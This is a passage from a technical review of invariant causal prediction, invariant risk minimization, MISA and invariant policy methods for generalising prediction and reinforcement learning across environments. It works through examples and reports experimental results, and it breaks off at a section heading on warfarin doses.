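Peters and colleagues offer several shortcuts for the search. If the test accepts the empty set, or two sets with no variable in common, the output must be empty and the search can stop. An analyst who assumes that the target has few parents needs to test only small sets. Ordinary regression can narrow the candidates beforehand, but it may drop a true parent. If it does so with probability at most α, the overall confidence falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

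They used two of these shortcuts on data about 6,170 yeast genes. For each target gene, they first selected ten possible causes and then tested only sets of up to three of them. This gives 176 subsets per target instead of all 1,024.

### The three-variable experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested linear MISA on a simulated task with three variables:

- next x₁ = x₁ + ε₁
- next x₂ = x₂ + ε₂
- next x₃ = x₂ + ε₃

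Linear MISA, trained in three environments that differed in the distributions of the noise terms, returned {x₁, x₂}. A linear predictor fitted to these two variables had no generalization error in new environments where x₃ was fixed at various values. The error of a linear predictor fitted to all three variables grew with the fixed value, and it can grow without limit if the weight on x₃ is nonzero. With a weight of 0.01, for example, fixing x₃ at 1,000 shifts the prediction by 10.

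The experiment shows that even a tiny weight on an irrelevant variable can be dangerous, but it is an easy test of the method. Neither x₁ nor x₂ influences the other, so if {x₁, x₂} is the correct set of ancestors, both must be direct causes of the reward. ICP could then find them in its first run, so the experiment does not test the search for indirect causes. The environments also change the noise in x₁ and x₂. This helps ICP detect them, but Theorem 1 rules out such changes.

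x₃ also doesn't influence the next value of any variable. If the reward depends only on x₁ and x₂, then x₃ adds no information once those two are known, and its weight in an ordinary regression is just sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. Pfister and colleagues note that when no variable affects another within the same time step, ordinary regression can already identify causes from the order of events. This works only if the observation includes all the relevant variables and they vary enough in the data. A standard significance test on pooled data might therefore have removed x₃ too, but in the gauge example, no amount of pooled data would have removed the gauge.

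### Nonlinear relations

Like ICP, linear MISA assumes linear relations. This assumption fails even in CartPole, where the pole's motion depends on the sine of its angle. If the relations are nonlinear, a linear test may reject the true parents, and the second step of the guarantee's proof then fails.

In one example from Heinze-Deml and colleagues, linear ICP selects an effect of the target. The environments change the distribution of X₁, and

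Y = X₁ + 0.5X₁² + N_Y,

X₂ = 0.5X₁² − X₁ + Y + N₂,

where N_Y and N₂ are independent Gaussian noise with equal variance. X₁ is the only cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X₂ = X₁² + N_Y + N₂, and rearranging gives

Y = X₁ + 0.5X₂ + 0.5(N_Y − N₂).

Because the two noise terms have equal variance, their difference is independent of their sum, and therefore of X₂. A linear regression on both X₁ and X₂ therefore has the same coefficients and residuals in every environment. A regression on X₁ alone does not, because a straight line cannot fit the curve. With unlimited data, linear ICP accepts only {X₁, X₂} and returns both variables. The example requires finely tuned functions, so this error should be rare. In a second example, linear ICP makes the milder mistake of returning an ancestor of the target instead of its parents.

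Heinze-Deml and colleagues replace the null hypothesis with a more general one, that the environment label gives no further information about Y once we know the variables in S. The rest of ICP stays the same. They compare six tests of this hypothesis. One predicts Y with and without the environment label and checks whether the label improves the prediction, but it misses environments that differ only in the amount of noise. Another predicts the label with and without Y. The most dependable test in their simulations was a nonlinear form of the residual test, which fits one flexible model to the pooled data and compares the residuals across environments.

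The extra generality weakens the guarantee. Heinze-Deml and colleagues cite a proof that no useful test of this hypothesis keeps its error rate below α for every possible distribution, so each test must assume the relations are simple in some way. In their simulations, all six tests kept the rate of wrong inclusions below the intended 5%. They measured success as the number of variables shared by the output and the true set, divided by the number that appear in either. The average score reached about a third for a target with one parent, but only about a tenth for a target with three. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 lowered the score for the one-parent target, because small errors in the fitted model became statistically significant and led the tests to reject the true set.

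Linear ICP is recommended when there are strong reasons to think the relations are linear, since it should detect more causes. An analyst who is unsure can start with the linear version and switch to a nonlinear one if it rejects every set of variables, correcting the significance level for the two attempts.

### Time series without environment labels

Sometimes the data come without environment labels. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) suggests using region and time period as labels in the physical sciences, where they often reflect changes in a process's conditions. But a robot's log may cover several changes of lighting or hardware that nobody recorded.

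For such cases, Pfister and colleagues developed a sequential version of ICP, which requires only that the data be in time order. In this version, a set is invariant if the same linear equation, with the same Gaussian noise, holds at every time step. To test a set, the method fits one regression to the whole series, divides the series into blocks at many possible change points, and compares the coefficients and residual variances between blocks. It then repeats the comparison on simulated noise to find how large a difference can arise by chance.

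Pfister and colleagues warn that locating the changes first and then running ordinary ICP on the resulting segments can invalidate the guarantee if the search for changes uses the candidate predictors. A search that uses only the target avoids this problem, but it can miss changes in the predictors that don't visibly affect the target.

The method can also handle a target that depends on its own past. It adds the last few values of every variable to each regression and then searches for causes within the current time step. Linear MISA does not look for causes within the same time step, because Zhang and colleagues assume there are none.

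Sequential ICP still needs something to change over time. Pfister and colleagues applied it to monthly data on the euro–Swiss franc exchange rate from 1999 to 2017. After they accounted for past values, the mean and the regression coefficients were fairly stable, so tests for changes in them could not reject the empty set. Only tests sensitive to the changing residual variance could reject it.

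## How is an invariant state learned from raw observations?

ICP needs a list of variables to test, and an image doesn't provide one. The same pixel can show the cart at one moment and the background at the next, so no fixed subset of pixels corresponds to the latent state. Arjovsky and colleagues add that it is awkward to assume a causal graph over the inputs, because the causal relationships are between the objects in front of the camera, not between pixels.

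The same difficulty arises with only two numbers. Take the version of the gauge example in which the gain is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, and the variance of the position is 1 and then 4. Suppose the agent receives x + g and x − g instead of the position x and the reading g. ICP now rejects every subset. Regressing the reward on both numbers gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 in the first environment and 0.70 and 0.30 in the second, and using one or neither leaves a residual variance that differs between environments. The average of the two numbers is x, which still predicts the reward in the same way in both environments, but this average is a function of the observation and not one of the variables ICP can select.

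Methods for raw observations therefore learn that function. An encoder φ, usually a neural network, turns each observation into a short list of numbers called a code. ICP predicts a target that is fixed in advance, such as the next velocity, but when a method predicts the next code, the encoder determines both the input and the target. An encoder that outputs 7 for every observation would make the next code perfectly predictable in every environment. Any such method therefore needs another term in its objective that penalizes uninformative codes.

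### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a code on which one predictor is the best possible in every training environment at once. Let w be a predictor that takes the code as input, and let L_e(w∘φ) be its expected error in environment e. IRM solves

minimize Σ_e L_e(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to: w minimizes L_e(w∘φ) in each training environment e.

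The sum favors accurate prediction, which rules out most codes that carry no information. The constraint enforces invariance. For squared error and a flexible w, it requires the average target given the code to be the same in every environment where that code occurs.

Checking the constraint requires solving a separate optimization problem in each environment every time the encoder changes. Arjovsky and colleagues show that a simpler penalty, the distance between w and each environment's own best predictor, can increase as the encoder approaches the right answer. Suppose the code contains the position and a scaled-down gauge reading, 0.01g. Regression offsets the scaling by raising the gauge's weight to 50 in one environment and 40 in the other. Shrinking the scale further widens the gap between these weights, which disappears only when the scale is exactly zero.

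Their practical version, IRMv1, lets φ output the prediction itself and multiplies it by a single number w, fixed at 1:

minimize Σ_e [ L_e(φ) + λ · (dL_e(wφ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over φ.

The derivative shows whether scaling all predictions up or down a little would reduce the error in environment e. If it would, the predictor is not optimal there, and λ sets the weight of the resulting penalty. Fixing w prevents training from shrinking the code and enlarging w to match, which would make the penalty disappear without changing any prediction.

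In the original gauge example, consider predictors of the form x + vg. At gain c, the derivative is

−2v · (c − v(c² + 1)).

The derivative is zero if v = 0 or if v is that environment's own best weight, which is 0.5 at gain 1 and 0.4 at gain 2. Only v = 0 makes it zero in both environments. At the pooled weight of 3/7, the derivative is −0.12 at gain 1 and +0.12 at gain 2. Pooled training stops there because the two derivatives cancel, but the sum of their squares is still positive.

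The squares sum to only 0.03, however, while dropping the gauge raises the total error from 0.71 to 2. By direct calculation, λ must exceed about 54 before a weight near zero minimizes the objective. Even then, gradient descent starting from the pooled weight will settle near 0.41, because the penalty is much larger at weights between there and zero. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is not convex and that the result depends on where training starts. If training can also adjust the weight on the position, the predictor 1.10x + 0.33g satisfies the constraint at both gains with less error than x, and ruling it out requires a third gain.

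Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on simulated linear data with three training environments, in eight set-ups, half of which mixed the variables as in the two-number example above. IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than pooled training or ICP in all eight. They also built an image task, Colored MNIST, from handwritten digits. The label marks whether the digit is below 5, but is wrong for a quarter of the images. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Pooled training scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, so it had learned to rely on colour. IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network trained on only grey images. The task suits IRM well because it has one spurious feature, whose reliability differs between the training environments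 and reverses in the test.

### The parts of nonlinear MISA

IRM was designed to predict a label. An agent also needs a code it can use to predict the results of its actions. The nonlinear version of MISA, from Zhang and colleagues, learns such a code. It splits each observation into two codes, one for the latent state and one for everything else. In the kitchen example, the dishes should go into the state code and the wallpaper into the other.

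| Part | Takes in | Produces | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| State encoder φ | observation x | state code z | one, shared |
| State dynamics F | z and the action a | predicted next state code | one, shared |
| Reward model r̂ | z, a and the next state code | predicted reward | one, shared |
| Remainder encoder ψ_e | observation x | remainder code h | one per environment |
| Remainder dynamics F_e | h and a | predicted next remainder code | one per environment |
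| Decoder D | both predicted next codes | predicted next observation | one, shared |
| Classifier C | z | probability of each environment | one, shared |

Two prediction errors, summed over the environments, train these parts:

J_D = Σ_e E[ (D(F(z, a), F_e(h, a)) − x′)² ],

J_R = Σ_e E[ (r̂(z, a, z′) − r)² ].

J_D is the error in predicting the next observation x′, such as the next video frame, and J_R is the error in predicting the reward r. Neither prevents the state code from also recording the wallpaper. That is the classifier's job. It learns to guess from z which environment the observation came from, and the encoder learns to make the guess as uncertain as possible. With H for the uncertainty (entropy) of the classifier's answer, the full objective is

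J = J_D + α_R · J_R − α_C · H(C(z)).

The designer chooses the weights α_R and α_C. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in each environment and stores what it observes.
2. Each environment's own encoder and dynamics model change so as to reduce J_D on that environment's data.
3. The shared encoder, dynamics and reward model change so as to reduce J on data from all the environments.
4. The classifier changes so as to guess the environment better.

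Steps 3 and 4 work against each other. If the state code contained the wallpaper, the classifier would soon learn to detect it, and the encoder could then raise H by removing it. Removing it wouldn't make the picture of the next frame less accurate, because the remainder code can carry the wallpaper instead.

The remainder encoder also receives the whole observation, so it can encode relevant features such as the dishes as well as spurious ones such as the wallpaper, and J_D does not penalize this. Only the reward term forces information into z. In CartPole, the current reward doesn't depend on the velocities, so they could end up in the remainder code. No term compares F(z, a) with the code of the next observation, which would directly check the transition condition.

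Zhang and colleagues' theory does use such a comparison. Suppose the reward model is never wrong by more than ε_R, and the predicted distribution of the next code is never further than ε_D from the true one. Suppose also that the value of a policy changes by at most L when the code changes by one unit. Then the value computed from the learned model differs from the true value by at most

(ε_R + γ L ε_D) / (1 − γ),

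where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If both errors are 0.01, L is 1 and γ is 0.99, the bound is about 2, on returns that could reach 100 if each reward is at most 1. But ε_R and ε_D are the largest errors over all observations, including those from new environments, whereas training reduces average errors on observations the agent has already seen, and in the case of the dynamics, errors in pixels rather than codes.

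### Three things called invariance

The classifier in MISA, the tests in ICP and the constraint in IRM are all described as based on invariance, but they differ in what must be equal across environments.

| Name used here | What must be the same in every environment | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Code matching | the distribution of z | MISA's classifier enforces it |
| Outcome matching | the distribution of the reward and the next code, given z and a | ICP tests it, one target at a time |
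| Predictor matching | the best predictor of the target from z | IRM seeks it |

Outcome matching implies predictor matching, at least for flexible predictors and codes that occur in every environment. Predictor matching doesn't imply outcome matching if only the amount of noise changes. Suppose the gusts in the gauge example are twice as strong in the second environment. The position predicts the mean reward just as well as before, so predictor matching holds and IRM can keep the position. But the variance of the reward around that mean rises from 1 to 4, so outcome matching fails and ICP rejects the position. Arjovsky and colleagues consider IRM's insensitivity to such changes an advantage.

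Code matching ignores the reward and the next state, so it can hold for a useless state and fail for a perfect one.

### How code matching can erase the state

Suppose the only thing that matters in a task is whether the agent is on the left or on the right. The reward is 0 on the left and 1 on the right in both of two environments, A and B. In the training data, the agent spends 80% of its time on the left in A and 20% in B. Consider a code that records the side and a code that records nothing:

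| Code | Distribution of the code | Mean reward given the code |
|---|---|---|
| Side | left 80% in A, 20% in B | left 0, right 1, in both |
| Nothing | identical in A and B | 0.2 in A, 0.8 in B |

The side is exactly the state the environments share, and it satisfies outcome and predictor matching. But it also helps predict the environment, since a classifier that answers A on the left and B on the right is correct 80% of the time. Erasing the side from the code reduces the classifier's accuracy to chance, but also breaks the relation between code and reward that was the same in both environments.

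MISA's encoder lowers its objective by erasing the side from the code once α_C is more than about 0.9 times α_R. Erasing the side raises the best classifier's uncertainty from 0.72 bits to 1 bit, which lowers the objective by 0.28α_C per observation. The reward model can then do no better than to predict 0.5 everywhere, and its squared error of 0.25 raises the objective by 0.25α_R. The error in predicting the next frame does not increase, because the remainder code can carry the side.

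A variable that affects the reward only later is even easier for the encoder to erase. In CartPole, the current reward is just as predictable without the velocity, so even a small α_C could be enough to make the encoder erase it.

In reinforcement learning, environments often differ in how frequently each state is visited, because this depends on the behaviour policy, the rule for choosing actions when the data were collected. Two kitchens that work the same way may still yield different mixtures of states, for instance because the agent learned faster in one of them. Ordinary data sets can also have unequal mixtures, but in reinforcement learning the mixture shifts as the agent learns.

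If the codes have the same distribution in A and B, any predictor that uses only the code outputs "right" with the same frequency p in both. "Right" is the correct answer 20% of the time in A and 80% of the time in B, so the predictor's error rate is at least |p − 0.2| in A and |p − 0.8| in B. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.6, whichever predictor is used and however the encoder was trained.

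Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general result of this kind. Domain adaptation trains a classifier on labelled data from one environment so that it works in another, where only unlabelled data are available, and a popular approach is to match the codes with a classifier much like MISA's. For two possible labels, they show that

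error in A + error in B ≥ ½ · (d_Y − d_Z)²

whenever d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Here d_Y measures how far apart the label distributions are in the two environments, d_Z does the same for the codes, and both run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. (The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance.) Matching the codes perfectly makes d_Z zero. In the left-right example, with the side as the label, d_Y² is 0.28 and the bound is 0.14. That is well below the 0.6 from the direct argument, and Zhao and colleagues note that their bound isn't always tight, but it covers any pair of label distributions.

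They also show that matched codes can fail even when the labels are equally common in both environments. In their example, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 in the first environment, with label 1 above −0.5, and between 1 and 2 in the second, with label 1 below 1.5. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect in both. If the encoder adds 1 to the inputs of the first environment and subtracts 1 from those of the second, both sets of codes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match exactly. But a code of 0.7 now means label 1 in the first environment and label 0 in the second. The labels are reversed in the same way at every other code, so any predictor that uses the codes and is right in one environment is wrong in the other.

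Unlike domain adaptation, MISA uses rewards from all its training environments, so this reversal would produce a large reward error during training. It has no reward data to guard against the reversal in a new environment.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in digit classifiers, using three data sets with different proportions of each digit: MNIST and USPS (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). In all four transfers they tried, accuracy in the new environment rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy in the original environment kept improving. This fits the theory, though prolonged training can also harm transfer in other ways. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls the approach fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ. Both problems also occur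 in transfer from simulation to real robots, where *DIRL* (2020) lists swapped classes and unequal class frequencies as the two main limitations of matching codes alone.

Arjovsky and colleagues make the same objection with an example in which 50% of labels are positive in the first environment and 90% in the second. They say accuracy in the second environment can be at most 20%, which appears to be a mistake. A classifier that is perfect in the first environment predicts "positive" half the time in both. In the second environment, it can therefore correctly label up to 50% of cases as positive and 10% as negative, for a maximum accuracy of 60%. Their conclusion still holds, because simply training on the first environment would have done better.

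One possible repair is to match the codes only among observations with the same reward. This works in the left-right example because the reward reveals the side. It can fail if the left side has two cells, one next to the right side and one further away, and the agent mostly occupies the far cell in A and the near cell in B. Both cells give a reward of 0, so this matching pushes the encoder to merge them, even though the agent needs one more step to reach the reward from the far cell. For a simple class of problems, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that when the distribution of inputs changes, this conditional matching almost always excludes every informative code with an invariant predictor.

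If every environment contributes the same mixture of latent states, code matching doesn't harm the state. A designer can sometimes arrange this by running the same policy in every environment, if the policy doesn't react to the spurious features.

### MISA's experiments

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues ran three experiments with nonlinear MISA, each with two training environments and ten random seeds. All three used tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of control problems in simulated physics.

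The first experiment tested prediction from images. It used Cheetah Run, a task in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run. The researchers gave each environment a random background colour, with two colours for training and two new ones for testing. They compared MISA trained on two environments with MISA trained on one, an ordinary model trained on the pooled data, and IRM. MISA with two environments predicted best on the new backgrounds. The pooled model benefited from seeing two colours but did less well. IRM's error started much higher and fell slowly, and the researchers found it very sensitive to tuning.

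The second experiment varied the camera angle instead of the background. An expert policy, trained on the animal's joint positions and velocities, supplied demonstrations in two environments filmed from different angles. The learner had to predict the expert's actions from images and was tested on a third angle. MISA's test error grew during training, but more slowly than that of the single-environment and pooled baselines, so MISA reduced the dependence on camera angle without removing it. Because the expert never saw the images, it should have visited the same mixture of states in both environments. This favours code matching, so the experiment couldn't have revealed the problem with unequal visits.

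The third experiment trained a policy and a state together on a task in which a cart swings a pole upright. The agent observed a short list of state variables rather than an image. Zhang and colleagues added a copy of one state variable, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other, and tested with a factor of 3. They also added an environment label to the observation and a little noise to the original variable, so that the copy was less noisy than the original. Suppose an agent estimated the variable by multiplying the copy by a single fixed weight. The weight that best fits the training data is 3/5, so at a factor of 3 the estimate would be 1.8 times the true value.

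The learner combined soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, with a linear encoder. MISA produced a much smaller gap between training and test performance than ordinary training on both environments or IRM applied to the part of the algorithm that estimates values. Ordinary training failed to generalize even without the added noise. A smaller gap is a weaker result than a higher test score, because a method can also close the gap by doing worse in training.

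Together the experiments show that the method can work when one known nuisance varies. Only the third uses reinforcement learning, and it uses no images, so none tests the whole process from raw pixels to a trained policy.

### Later methods

MISA assumes that only the observations differ between environments. *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (Zhang, Sodhani et al., 2020) lets the dynamics differ too, as when the same car drives on dry and icy roads, but keeps the reward function the same. Each environment has a hidden parameter θ that stays fixed during an episode, and the next latent state depends on the current latent state, the action and θ. The method learns one observation encoder and one dynamics model for all environments, and a second encoder estimates θ from each environment's label.

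This handles the two factories, where a worn machine breaks with probability 0.5 in one and 0.8 in the other. The machine's condition alone could not be a shared state, but the condition and θ together determine the probability of a breakdown, so one model works for both.

To give θ a useful scale, the method trains the distance between two environments' parameters to equal the distance between the next states that the model predicts for them. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues define this as the largest difference over all states and actions, but in practice they average over the states that the behaviour policy visits. The model predicts normal distributions, for which the distance has a simple formula. In one dimension it is

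√( (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² ).

If the model predicts a next speed of 20 with standard deviation 1 on a dry road, and 23 with standard deviation 5 on ice, the distance between the two predictions is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Training then adjusts the two parameters so that the distance between them moves towards 5.

This scale enters a bound on transfer. If an agent uses the policy it learned in environment i in environment j, its value falls short of the best possible by at most

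ε_R + γ · (ε_T + ε_θ + ‖θ_i − θ_j‖) · R_max / (2(1 − γ)),

where the three ε terms are the errors in the reward, the transitions and the estimate of θ_i, and R_max is the largest reward. With no such errors, a discount factor of 0.9, a largest reward of 1 and parameters that differ by 0.3, the loss is at most 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.35, out of a possible return of 10. The bound gets worse as the environments move apart, while an invariant predictor in the gauge example has the same error at every gain.

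In a new environment, the agent can estimate θ from a few samples, or use the average of the training values if it has none. For a third factory, that average would be a breakage probability of roughly 0.65, which may be far off. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues report that the method outperforms other multi-task and meta-learning methods in both situations. The method treats differences between environments in nearly the opposite way to MISA, because it keeps a description of what differs and uses it to adapt. This makes sense if the difference affects what the agent should do, but not for features like the wallpaper, which have no effect on it.

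*Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (2025) learns a block MDP's latent state as a set of discrete codes, which fits the assumption that there are finitely many latent states. It builds on an earlier method for finding abstract states that preserve the Markov property, meaning that the current abstract state and action are enough to predict the next abstract state. In the demonstration task, an agent must move from a random point to a goal using noisy observations of the true state.

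da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, survey the wider field and treat causal representation learning as one of its five areas. They also supply eleven test environments, including versions of CartPole with spurious features and a wrapper that adds visual distractions, and four algorithms. One of these, CausalPPO, is a version of PPO that they describe as ignoring spurious features by construction. They report that it closes 99.8% to 100% of the performance gap that such features cause in CartPole. A result that close to perfect is good evidence that the features were responsible for the gap. It is weaker evidence that an algorithm can find such features for itself, and CartPole, with its four state variables, is a long way from the images that made learned encoders necessary.

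## Can the policy be made invariant instead of the state?

The methods so far first look for an invariant state representation, then use ordinary reinforcement learning to choose actions. Such a representation may contain more than the agent needs, because it has to support predictions of reward and of what happens next, and an agent can often pick good actions without predicting reward accurately. Several researchers have therefore required the decisions themselves to be invariant. They disagree about what should stay the same, and in the gauge example that choice determines whether the agent uses the gauge.

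### Following the gauge or ignoring it

Suppose the agent chooses an action a, either +1 or −1, and receives the reward

R = x + aU.

The agent's goal is to choose an action a with the same sign as the unobserved gust U. The gauge still reads g = cU + N, where N is noise and the gain c is 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other. Both U and N are Gaussian.

One policy follows the sign of the gauge. Given a reading g, the gust averages cg/(c² + 1), so the term aU averages c|g|/(c² + 1). The reading has variance c² + 1, so |g| averages √(2/π) · √(c² + 1). Multiplying these together, the policy earns an average of

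√(2/π) · c/√(c² + 1) ≈ 0.80 · c/√(c² + 1)

per step from this term. That is 0.56 at gain 1, 0.71 at gain 2 and −0.56 at gain −1. A policy that ignores the gauge earns 0 from the term at every gain.

In this version an agent that ignores the gauge has nothing to base its choice on. If the reward is a(x + U) instead, it can follow the sign of the position. An agent trained on the pooled data would follow the sign of x + 3g/7, using the pooled weight from the original example. With a position of mean 0 and variance 1, the average rewards are:

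| Gain | Reward x + aU: follow gauge | Reward x + aU: ignore gauge | Reward a(x + U): position and gauge | Reward a(x + U): position only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.56 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 2 (training) | 0.71 | 0 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 0 (disconnected) | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| −1 (backwards) | −0.56 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

With the reward x + aU, a gain far above the training range does no harm to the policy, although it ruined the pooled predictor of reward. The policy uses only the sign of the reading, and a higher gain makes the sign more reliable. A disconnected gauge does no harm either. Following the gauge is therefore better for a designer who is sure that no future gauge will be wired backwards, however much the gains vary. It is also better on average if reversals are uncommon. If the other gauges are like those in training, ignoring the gauge earns more reward on average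 only when more than about 53% of gauges are reversed, with gain −1. Ignoring it is better for a designer who cares about the worst environment and cannot rule out a reversal.

With the reward a(x + U), the gauge competes with a reliable signal, so it does harm sooner. It improves the agent's choices at gains above about 0.21 and worsens them below that. Even a disconnected gauge therefore worsens them, which is a reason to leave it out.

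### One action rule for all training environments

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, made an early attempt to build such policies. They took the form of invariant risk minimization (IRM) and replaced predictions with actions. Their method, IPO, looks for an encoder φ and a policy π that acts on its codes:

maximize Σ_e R_e(π∘φ) over φ and π,

subject to: π maximizes R_e(π∘φ) in each training environment e.

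Here R_e is the expected return in environment e.

To train it, Sonar and colleagues give each environment its own policy, but the agent always acts on the average of these policies. They update the policies in turn, each time using PPO to raise the average policy's return in that policy's environment while the other policies stay fixed. Training aims for a point where no policy can raise the return in its own environment by changing alone. Under mild technical conditions, such points correspond to policies that satisfy the constraint, though the updates are not guaranteed to reach one. Feeding raw observations to the policies worked about as well as using the encoder.

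The clearest results came from linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the state and the action, and the agent minimizes a quadratic cost. The observation contained full information about a 20-dimensional state, followed by 1,000 distracting numbers. These were also linear functions of the state, but the functions differed between environments. The costs in a new environment were as follows, with lower being better:

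| Method | 2 training environments | 10 training environments |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 97.7 | 68.8 |
| Pooled training, two-layer policy | 86.2 | 51.4 |
| IPO without an encoder | 78.8 | 43.2 |
| IPO with a learned encoder | 71.3 | 45.3 |
| Best policy with direct access to the state | 32.1 | 32.1 |

IPO's advantage depended on the number of distractors. With 100 distractors and five training environments, the two-layer policy had a lower cost (36.3) than either version of IPO (42.5 and 38.5).

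The other two experiments gave weaker evidence. In a small grid world, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys and was tested with grey ones. IPO averaged a reward of 0.85, and PPO trained on pooled data averaged 0.80. The standard deviation between runs was 0.03 for IPO and 0.12 for PPO, so the gain in consistency is clearer than the gain in reward.

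In the third experiment, a simulated robot trained on doors with hinge friction of 0 or 0.1, then tried to open doors with friction of 1.1 to 1.5. At the highest friction, IPO succeeded 81.0% of the time and PPO 78.2%, with standard deviations of about 13 points over five runs. The learned behaviour differed more than the scores. IPO learned to hook the handle in all five runs, while PPO learned to push with the outside of the hook in three, which works less reliably on stiff doors.

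Sonar and colleagues left guarantees for new environments to future work, and the gauge example shows why their condition alone cannot provide them. With the reward x + aU, following the sign of the gauge is the best policy at both gain 1 and gain 2. This policy satisfies the constraint and earns more than ignoring the gauge, so it scores higher on IPO's objective, but it fails when the gauge is reversed.

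With the reward a(x + U), an encoder can keep the gauge and still satisfy the constraint, even though the best rules for using position and gauge differ slightly between the two environments. If the encoder outputs only the single number x + 3g/7, following its sign is the best use of it at both gains.

### Invariant policies

In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) proposed a stricter condition and proved what it guarantees for a simpler task, the contextual bandit. In each round, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward, and its action doesn't affect later rounds. In their multi-environment version, environments can differ in how the observed and hidden variables are generated, but the reward must depend on the observation, the hidden variables and the action in the same way everywhere. The gauge example fits this setting.

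They call a set S of observed variables invariant if, when an agent acts on those variables alone, the distribution of the reward given S is the same in every environment. (Their formal definition uses the causal graph, and the two versions agree under standard assumptions.) An invariant policy uses only the variables in such a set.

When the reward is x + aU and the action ignores the gauge, the position alone is an invariant set, because the reward given the position has mean x and variance 1 at every gain. The position and gauge together are not an invariant set. Given position x and gauge reading g, the expected reward for a = +1 is x + 0.5g at gain 1 and x + 0.4g at gain 2.

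Testing is complicated because the agent must act on S alone, but the behaviour policy that collected the data may have used other features too. Suppose that policy followed the gauge 80% of the time and did the opposite 20%. The mean reward given the position is then x + 0.34 at gain 1 and x + 0.43 at gain 2. With enough data, an ordinary invariance test would reject the position as invariant, even though the difference would disappear under a policy that ignores the gauge.

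Saengkyongam and colleagues correct for this with an off-policy test, which uses data from one policy to check what would happen under another:

1. Choose a test policy that uses only the variables in S. For the position, this could be a fair coin flip.
2. Weight each record by the probability of its action under the test policy, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Here the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 when the agent followed the gauge and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 when it did the opposite.
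3. Draw a new sample from each environment's data according to these weights.
4. Run the residual test from invariant causal prediction (ICP) on the new samples.

After the weighting, the two kinds of record count equally, since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 are both 0.5. The mean reward given the position is then x at both gains, so the position passes the test. The method needs a behaviour policy that takes every action at least some of the time, because weighting cannot supply actions missing from the data.

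Testing one policy per set is enough because, under the paper's assumptions, a set that is invariant for one policy using only its variables is invariant for all such policies. The learner then finds the best policy for each accepted set and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. If two accepted sets have no variable in common, ICP returns an empty set, but this method would give the agent two usable policies to choose from.

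### What the theorem guarantees

Let π* be the invariant policy with the highest total reward in the training environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that an invariant set exists and that any set which looks invariant in training is also invariant in new environments. They then prove two results.

The weaker guarantee is that in every environment, including new ones, π* earns at least as much as any policy that always takes the same action. With the reward a(x + U), for example, always choosing +1 averages 0, while following the position averages 0.80. The agent that also uses the gauge lacks this guarantee and averages less than 0 once the gain falls below −7/3.

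The stronger guarantee is that no policy at all has a higher worst-case reward than π*. This needs two more assumptions:

- Every hidden variable affects the reward directly.
- For every environment, there is another with the same distribution of observations in which the unstable variables carry no information about the hidden ones.

A disconnected gauge illustrates the last assumption. If its gain is 0 but its noise has variance 2, its readings are distributed exactly like those of a working gauge with gain 1, so the agent cannot tell the two apart from its observations. The disconnected gauge's readings cannot help the agent, so no policy beats the best invariant one in that environment. A policy's worst case is at most what it earns there, which gives the result.

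If all future gains lie between 1 and 2, no such environment exists, and following the gauge is better in every environment the agent will meet. The theorem also allows the two policies to tie. If the reward is x + aU and no gain is below 0, both policies have a worst case of 0.

### Why hidden variables matter

Saengkyongam and colleagues also prove that if nothing relevant is hidden, ordinary training on pooled data already finds a policy with the best worst-case reward. Their condition is that the environment has no further influence on the reward once the observation and the action are known. Each action then has the same expected reward for a given observation in every environment, so the best action is also the same. The policy's average reward may still differ between environments because some observations may occur more often in one than in another.

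This argument fails when a variable is hidden, because the same observation can be evidence for different values of that variable in different environments. With the reward x + aU, the best action after a positive gauge reading is +1 in training and −1 when the gauge is reversed. If the observation included the gust U, the best action would be the sign of U in every environment, and a policy trained on the pooled data would learn to ignore the gauge.

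The proof assumes that every observation can occur in every environment, and learning the policy requires enough data to estimate the reward for each one. Neither condition is met when a robot enters a kitchen with unfamiliar wallpaper. In a block MDP, the image identifies the latent state, so nothing relevant is hidden, but a network trained on other kitchens may still respond arbitrarily to the new wallpaper.

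The linear-quadratic experiment is another such case. The observation contained the whole state, but within one environment the observations filled only a 20-dimensional slice of a 1,020-dimensional space. Many policies did equally well on the training slices, but only some ignored the distractors. More varied training data would fix this kind of failure. It would not fix the failure caused by a hidden gust, because the pooled weight on the gauge is correct for the training environments.

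### Simulated tasks and warfarin doses

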